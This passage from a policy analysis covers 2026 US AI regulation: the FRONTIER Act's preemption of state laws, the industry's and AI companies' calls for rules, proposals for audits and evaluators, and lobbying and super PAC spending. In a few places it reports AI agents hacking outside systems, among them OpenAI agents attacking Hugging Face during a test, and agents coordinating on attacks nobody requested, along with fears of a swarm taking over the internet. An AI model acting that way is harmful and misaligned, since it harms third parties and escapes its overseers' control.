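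The Secretary could then order the developer to stop developing, releasing or even internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Investors' warnings in 2024 about prison under SB 1047 were based on a perjury clause. The FRONTIER Act does contain a real criminal penalty, but only for people who defy an order. The bill would also benefit developers by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

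The bill also covers some newcomers that the state laws mostly spare. It defines a "large" developer as one that over three years has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A startup that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on AI development and sold $60 million worth of services in three years would have only the light duties of a small developer in California, but under the federal bill it would have to pay for a yearly audit. Under the entry-barrier theory, incumbents would be expected to ask for such a change. No evidence shows that they did, and a company with $1 billion to spend can afford an auditor. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them, so the law would tend to cover fewer firms over time.

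### What it would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause appears to cover laws already in force despite the word "new", because it also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the sponsors' explanation, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that deploy AI, their protections for children and their control over what they buy. Whistleblower protections are in none of the three areas, so they would probably survive too.

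The July override, in Section 9, is much narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. The timing also favours developers. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For up to a year, a large developer might have neither the state duty nor its federal replacement. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress to close this gap.

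The clause on incidents would also leave a gap for smaller models. It would stop states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving AI models of any size, but the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. Developers of smaller, specialised models would therefore not have to report incidents to state or federal officials. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought such models might be as dangerous as the large ones.

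Even so, several safety advocates thought the exchange worth making. *What They're Saying*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes people from nine organisations praising the bill. Bullock, who had rejected the June draft as written, called the new one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft but that important issues remained. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, one of the laws the bill was meant to override. Supporting preemption is therefore not in itself a sign of capture. Whether a group like Encode will give up its own law depends on what the public would get in return.

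LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed the bill waiting in committee in early September.

### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of preemption mostly argue that a company cannot follow fifty sets of rules. In the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. States may also define AI products differently, which leaves developers unsure whether a law applies. Schruers thinks small businesses suffer most from these differences, and that some may stop serving a state where compliance is too hard.

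His example describes a real problem, because a company may be unable to obey both a law that requires it to collect information and one that forbids it to keep that information. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rarely conflict in that way. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and much of the same wording. Where they differ, one is usually stricter, and meeting the stricter rule costs more but doesn't put the company in breach of the other. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send the same facts to California, which allows 15 days.

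The argument about small firms also fits these laws badly, since their main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Small businesses are more likely to have trouble with rules about deploying AI in hiring or lending, which differ more from state to state and may well burden a firm with no lawyers. The FRONTIER Act would leave those rules in place, so small companies that use AI would get little relief, while large developers would no longer have to deal with three states. If small firms were the main concern, one would expect the industry to ask Congress to exempt them or set common definitions for them.

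Butler, on the same panel, agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress to copy the strongest state protections. Courts already set aside state rules that directly conflict with federal ones, so he saw no need for Congress to ban the rest. Fiefia said that states had acted because Congress had not, and he said of a temporary freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, a concession many opponents of preemption would not make, but he wanted states to keep control over child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

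### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster without the state laws.

The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow AI adoption, how much faster adoption raises productivity, and how much of the added income is collected in tax. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in added revenue implies more than $3 trillion in additional output over the period. Broadband Breakfast notes that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue fell in proportion,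 the total saving would drop to about $320 billion. If businesses are slow to adopt AI for other reasons, such as cost or unreliable results, most of the saving disappears.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only enacted bills bind anyone, so the number introduced is a poor measure of the burden on business. Nor does the number enacted tell us much about safety regulation, since "AI laws" can include laws on deepfakes or a state's own purchases.

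The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act and concerns preemption in general, so it should not be used to argue for Section 9(b), which removes only certain duties on developers. Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework is unlikely to deter a hospital or a bank from buying its AI system. Savings to the federal budget are also a poor measure of the public interest, because people hurt by an AI system would bear most of their losses themselves.

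The size of CCIA's estimate comes almost entirely from assumptions that CCIA chose, and its members would benefit from preemption. This doesn't make the estimate dishonest, since some state laws surely slow adoption and economists often have to guess at such effects.

### Where the companies stand

Trade associations have argued for preemption more openly than most of their members. CCIA asked for a national standard and opposed Connecticut's bill, but that doesn't show what Amazon, Google or Meta would accept in exchange for an override. Neither CCIA nor any AI company is among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act. Her office chose whom to quote, so their absence doesn't prove that Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon opposed the bill. Letters from these companies about Section 9(b) and the audit duties would be much better evidence.

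OpenAI's record is longer and mixed. In 2025 it asked California to accept federal safety agreements in place of state duties. That request fits the charge of corrosive capture, because it would have replaced enforceable duties with agreements that OpenAI had largely made already. Its support for the Illinois law is more consistent with wanting one binding standard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund a super PAC that campaigned for a national standard, but his donations are not a company position.

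Anthropic has said it prefers federal rules, but it endorsed SB 53 without waiting for them. That endorsement is hard to reconcile with support for overriding state laws without replacing them. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would insist on keeping stricter state laws once Congress had acted.

Andreessen Horowitz is closer to wanting the state laws gone. If a court accepted the firm's constitutional argument against laws like SB 53, it could strike them down, and the federal government would have no duty to replace them. The firm says it is protecting startups, and it may sincerely expect state laws to spread and tighten. However, SB 53 imposes almost no requirements on startups, so such a ruling would at first mainly benefit the incumbents that the firm accuses of regulatory capture.

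### The November rewrite

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaces ceiling preemption with floor preemption. State laws more protective than the federal bill would stay in force, and the federal rule would apply wherever a state had a weaker law or none.

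Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

A federal floor would deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption. Illinois could keep its audits, and Massachusetts could still require outside evaluators to judge how dangerous a model is. Companies could still face different state rules above the national minimum. The change followed an election rather than a new finding about state laws, so it mostly reflects who will hold power in January.

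The outline also leaves courts or regulators with the difficult task of deciding how to judge whether a state law is "more protective". New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but most events count as incidents only after someone has been hurt. The July version of the federal bill would count the theft of a model's weights immediately. If a court compares the laws as a whole, New York's might be overridden, but if it compares them clause by clause, the 72-hour deadline might stay in force alongside the broader federal definition. Developers would have an incentive to argue for whichever reading leaves them with lighter requirements.

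Schruers came close to giving the industry's answer at the panel on 1 December. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, adding that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor does not provide a harmonized approach, so CCIA has reason to oppose it, but Keith does not report him rejecting it outright. On audits, he said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That could be a constructive proposal or a way to delay audits, depending on how long the standards take.

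Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be very comprehensive.

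## The September 2026 calls by AI companies for regulation

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the most capable models, asked for binding rules on themselves. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with the government's help. This is the strongest recent case for the entry-barrier charge, because both companies wanted more regulation of their field while preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic wanted competitors to be able to agree on how fast to move.

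### OpenAI's essay and the four bills

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and urged it to act before it adjourned. He also announced OpenAI's support for these California bills:

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Lets the state designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks | Auditors that seek the designation |
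| AB 1405 | Creates a registry and independence rules for AI auditors | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots used by minors | Chatbot operators |
| AB 1864 | Requires companies to follow federal screening standards for gene synthesis | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of the equipment |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119 puts duties on a company like OpenAI, and Lehane wrote that it builds on protections ChatGPT already had. The endorsements came after all four had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day the essay appeared. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, though the company had welcomed that law only after Newsom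 signed it.

Other requests would place a greater burden on OpenAI. In August it had called on California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Lehane said one duty the company had sought in the state would require developers to notify the victim promptly in writing if a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or testing. That duty would have applied in July, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

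The essay fairly clearly contradicts the entry-barrier charge. Lehane wanted federal duties to fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not on startups, and he warned against "open-weights policy by another name". A company trying to shut out small rivals or open models would ask for the opposite. But Lehane endorsed no federal bill, even though the FRONTIER Act contained much of what he asked for and had been in committee since July. The essay also doesn't mention liability.

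### Who may audit, and who pays

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under review. Auditors' annual fees pay for the registry, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

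SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets such an organisation charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client to be hired again. The state can suspend an organisation's designation over conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

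Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but a developer that does gets evidence it can use in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count the audit in the company's favour. A victim could still win by showing that the company was careless, whereas the Illinois shield bill would have required proof of recklessness or intent. An audit costs a large developer less per customer than it costs a small one, so the benefit slightly favours incumbents.

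Earlier drafts offered developers much more. A 2025 draft would have had private bodies certify AI systems and given developers with certified models a legal presumption in their favour, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a very similar scheme, in which the government authorises and oversees private certifiers, developers choose whether to seek certification, and certified developers are protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The enacted law keeps private assessors and voluntary participation but offers very little of the legal protection.

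By June 2026 the bill had changed again. *SB 813* (2026), a 1 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would have set both minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced" safety standards. When designating organisations, the commission would have considered whether they could verify that a model's level of risk was appropriate. The final law has no commission or advanced standards. Instead, an existing state agency designates organisations for their expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods for doing so.

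The changes therefore helped both the public and the developers. Lawmakers removed the presumption, which was the part of the bill most valuable to a large developer, and it is hard to see why they would have done so if those developers controlled them. Dropping the advanced standards, however, made it less likely that California would specify what good safety practice requires. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, which gives the industry a say in the criteria.

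In July, a group called Fathom was sponsoring SB 813, AI safety organisations supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. The committee quoted at length Anthropic's general support for independent evaluation, but this was not a recorded position on SB 813. AB 1405 had also faced industry opposition in 2025, including from the trade group TechCA, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

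Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that moved several of their deadlines forward to 2027. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and on a government-verified "kill switch". If California made such checks compulsory, the organisations it had designated would gain real power over developers, so their independence would matter much more than under a voluntary scheme.

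### Amodei's plan to slow down together

Anthropic began calling for stricter rules before the summer's incidents. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. This resembles the licence Altman proposed in 2023, except that Amodei wanted it to apply to current models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

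In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

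- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly could be one. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. An article in Lawfare called a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the form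 of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, described this as a request for an antitrust waiver and reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the requested exemption "a ruse". However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites an earlier request by Anthropic for regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows.

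A coordinated slowdown could save AI companies money. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut that to $5 billion, each saves $5 billion and neither falls behind, while customers wait longer for better products. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

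How much a limit would hurt competition depends on its form. Slower companies can catch up with the leaders if no company may pass a certain level of capability until evaluators approve, but the leaders keep their lead if the limit is on how fast each company may improve. Amodei's phrase about the rate of progress could refer to either kind of limit.

George Stigler, the capture theorist, argued in 1964 that cartels tend to fail because members cheat when the others can't detect it. Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They would detect cheating equally well whether the companies had agreed to slow down for safety or for profit, so an agreement would have to be judged by its terms.

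David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption, which in his view would let them form a cartel. He also objected to evaluators policing competitors that he said were "not even at the frontier", and to an approval process that would replace product liability.

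Sacks was right that nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI had done so before. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the danger remains if its competitor builds the same model. Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between two companies with a duopoly, which is the problem he told them to stop pretending about.

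His point about weaker competitors is better. Amodei wanted regulation to cover all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Rules that slowed companies below the dangerous level of capability would protect the leaders and do little for safety, but if the rules exempted those companies until they reached that level, the leaders would be giving up part of their advantage.

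### The donors and METR

Sacks also claimed that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erick Erickson later developed the argument in a Townhall column, claiming that part-owners of Anthropic fund the movement demanding AI regulation, that this movement will supply the regulator's experts, and that METR will become the evaluator. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column at his request. Each of these claims needs checking, regardless of who wrote the column.

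The column is right about the link to the investors but wrong to say that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first large funding round. In its May 2021 announcement, Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Both men are also major donors to AI safety work, Moskovitz through the foundation Good Ventures and Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

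The link from the donors to public advocacy is weaker. The column's main example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He had received a Good Ventures scholarship in 2022, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people who run groups funded through Tallinn's fund. A grant shows that a donor liked someone's work, but not that the donor decided what that person would say four years later. Anthropic also had little to gain from a former employee attacking its industry just before the company sold shares.

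The American Conservative reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker closely tied to Good Ventures, partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The family connection is a fair reason for concern about any evaluator that depends on Open Philanthropy's money. But METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its own account of its funding conflicts with the claim about Open Philanthropy. A full list of METR's donors, with sums and dates, would show whether Open Philanthropy has funded it.

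Even if every link held, together they would show only a shared outlook and a possible conflict of interest. Establishing capture would require evidence that the donors or Anthropic used the money to obtain a rule or a favourable evaluation. There are some signs of independence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the method behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. He also describes sharp criticism of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a leading advocate of state safety laws.

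An evaluator with no ties to these donors can have a more direct conflict of interest. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture has far more to lose by displeasing Anthropic than an organisation that refuses Anthropic's money.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' public manifestos, raised a more basic objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator Anthropic invites in can report a problem but can't force the company to fix it.

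### Four explanations for the calls

The companies may want to protect themselves from rivals, avoid harsher laws and bolster their reputations before their share offerings, and they may also be concerned about safety. These motives lead to different positions on audits, liability and open models.

| Explanation | Audits | Liability | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from rivals | Required of small firms too | Replaced by an approval process that small firms struggle to afford | Restricted |
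| Avoidance of harsher law | Limited to checking a company's own promises | Reduced by a shield or left alone | Little interest either way |
| Reputation before share offerings | Visible and mostly voluntary | Avoided as a topic | No controversial position |
| Concern after the incidents | Able to stop a dangerous release | Kept, as a reason to be careful | Restricted only at dangerous levels of capability |

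OpenAI's essay fits the first explanation badly, because it proposes exempting startups and defends open models. Amodei's proposals fit it somewhat better, because mandatory testing before release would delay newcomers and a slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. The American Conservative suggested that open models might be the greatest long-term threat to both companies and noted that Amodei did not mention them. But if he wanted rules against open models, he would probably have asked for them. His compute threshold would also spare most small developers.

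The second explanation has stronger support. In May, Lehane told Axios that "bad politics" could crush AI companies if they didn't share the wealth they created. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarised him as saying that the companies need light regulation. By mid-September, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI. A company that expected such a bill would have reason to support a milder law first. OpenAI's silence on liability also fits this explanation, since it had backed the Illinois liability shield five months earlier.

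The best evidence against Anthropic is a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argues that it would also have made it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. If so, the draft conflicts with Amodei's public call in June for a government that could stop unsafe releases. A draft bill is better evidence than an essay because it shows what the company wanted written into law.

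The share offerings gave both companies a reason to look responsible. They called for regulation while news of rogue agents was still coming out. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems on the day OpenAI published its essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow, and noted elsewhere that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the offering. A coordinated slowdown could also cut training costs, which would please investors.

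But reputation does not fully explain the calls for regulation. Forecasting that AI agents might soon take over the internet is a strange way to attract investors, and promising to slow down threatens the growth they are paying for. The best test will come after both companies have sold their shares. If they then lose interest in mandatory audits, the reputation explanation will be much more plausible.

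Concern about safety explains some actions that the other explanations don't. OpenAI asked for a duty to notify the victims of incidents like its own. Anthropic offered evaluators access without waiting for competitors, and had opposed the Illinois liability shield in the spring. The reporter Reed Albergotti had concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his colleagues "aren't faking it". The summer's incidents can't fully explain the September calls, though, because Amodei had already called for binding tests in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

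Sincere concern also doesn't rule out capture. Someone who believes his company is the most careful may think the public is safer if the company stays ahead, and may then favour rules that keep it there. On the evidence so far, the best explanation for OpenAI's positions is that it wants moderate rules before harsher ones arrive, along with some real alarm. Alarm seems to matter more for Anthropic, but the leaked draft shows why its public essays are a poor guide to which laws it would accept.

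### Meta and the White House Accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different line on 15 September. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position resembles Sacks's view that each company can decide for itself. It also suits Meta, which is trying to catch up and would lose from any limit on how fast it may improve.

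Two weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* described the signing companies' executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

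Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge described this kind of outcome a year earlier in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that practices companies present as protective, such as model evaluations and alignment techniques, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This can happen even when companies do the safety work well, because a lawmaker who sees auditors already at work may conclude that no law is needed.

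The Accord and the corrosive charge both fit their argument well, since a company that signs the Accord can claim to have auditors without giving anyone the power to act on what they find. Meta's signature is consistent with its preference for deciding such matters itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures are more awkward, because both companies had argued that month that voluntary commitments were not enough. They could still defend signing as a first step, and Lehane had written that industry standards should "complement—not replace" federal rules. If Congress cites the Accord as a reason to leave the FRONTIER Act in committee, their response would show whether they meant it.

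## Lobbying budgets and election spending

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on federal lobbying than ever before in the same quarter that they called for binding rules. From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, while the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Much larger sums of AI money went to both sides in the November elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates.

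### What the lobbying totals include

The three filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gave a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia, which used a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two companies used the definition in the lobbying law. The tax definition can include state-level lobbying, so the companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which could count some money twice, so the lower figure is safer.

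The older technology companies spend more on lobbying. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* cites a count by the reform group Issue One that puts 2025 spending by OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, at $50.9 million. Nvidia spent about $6 million of that. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that OpenAI's quarterly spending first exceeded $1 million in 2026, so OpenAI spent at most $4 million in 2025. That leaves more than $40 million for Meta and Alphabet.

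The table adds the third-quarter filings to first-half totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and indicate the scale of spending, not its current level.

| Firm | Federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $6.04 million | January–September 2026 |
| Anthropic | $5.64 million | January–September 2026 |
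| OpenAI | $3.75 million | January–September 2026 |
| Google | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | Recent years |
| Microsoft | At least $2 million a quarter | Since 2021 |
| Meta | $5.1 million | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Amazon | $4.3 million | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $120,000 | Third quarter of 2023, its first as a registered lobbyist |

Meta still spent the most on lobbying of the large technology companies in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). But it would lobby heavily even if no AI safety law had ever been proposed, because Congress also considers bills on privacy, children's safety online, competition and tax. Nvidia's lobbying filing lists 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls. One of the lobbying firms it hires disclosed work on the semiconductor trade, according to Bloomberg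 Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

Even companies that do little besides AI lobby on much more than safety. Anthropic's third-quarter list of lobbying issues includes chip exports, a children's safety bill and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's includes copyright as well as safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for its best models. It also includes antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which is similar to, but narrower than, the legal cover Amodei wanted for a joint slowdown.

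Counts limited to AI are also too broad. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of those registered in Washington, worked on AI that year, but it counted data centres and self-driving cars as AI issues. The filings also don't show which side a company took. The totals cover only federal lobbying, so they exclude any state-level spending against SB 53, and the frontier AI laws that passed were all state laws.

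The lobbying totals show how much access these firms can afford, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up with older firms. (Anthropic reported at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, about a fortieth of what it spent three years later.) But the totals provide almost no evidence for or against capture. Campaign money is more informative, because the groups that spend it have to name the candidates they support or oppose.

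### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025, saying it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", and it wants one national approach to AI in place of state laws. It borrowed its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, with it, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Its advertisements are often about immigration or the economy and don't mention AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported. Public First started a few months later to counter it and supports candidates who want stricter rules.

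| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, about $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit |
| Raised | $80.8 million by the main super PACs | $80 million by the nonprofit |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
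| Position on preemption | For a national standard that overrides state laws | Against an override without adequate federal safeguards |
| Committees for Democrats and Republicans | Think Big; American Mission | Jobs and Democracy; Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The information about Leading the Future's donors comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The spending totals come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

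In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs' filings show $80.8 million, as compiled by Citation Needed, the newsletter of the independent researcher Molly White. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which does not disclose its income. Some was only promised, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, later backed out of giving a further $25 million.

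The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). It therefore spent about $60 million, which is consistent with Bloomberg's "at least $54 million". Citation Needed's lower figure of $37.3 million counts only independent expenditures, meaning direct spending for or against federal candidates. It leaves out items such as staff, consultants and money the network gave to a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. All these sums may still change, because reports covering the final weeks were not due until 3 December, according to Akin's *Compliance Reminder* (2026).

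Both networks have hidden money. Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025), and the public can't find out who paid for it. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Anthropic announced its gifts, but the nonprofit doesn't have to say who gave the rest. By this measure, Leading the Future, the main anti-regulation super PAC, is more open about its donors than Public First Action, which supports transparency laws.

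### Company money and personal money

The label "Anthropic network" for Public First is more accurate than "OpenAI network" for Leading the Future, though news reports often use both. OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife gave their own money to Leading the Future, and OpenAI is not among the top donors in Transformer's tracker. OpenAI also took a different position from the super PAC. In May it testified in favor of the audits in Illinois, while Leading the Future was spending millions against a sponsor of New York's weaker law.

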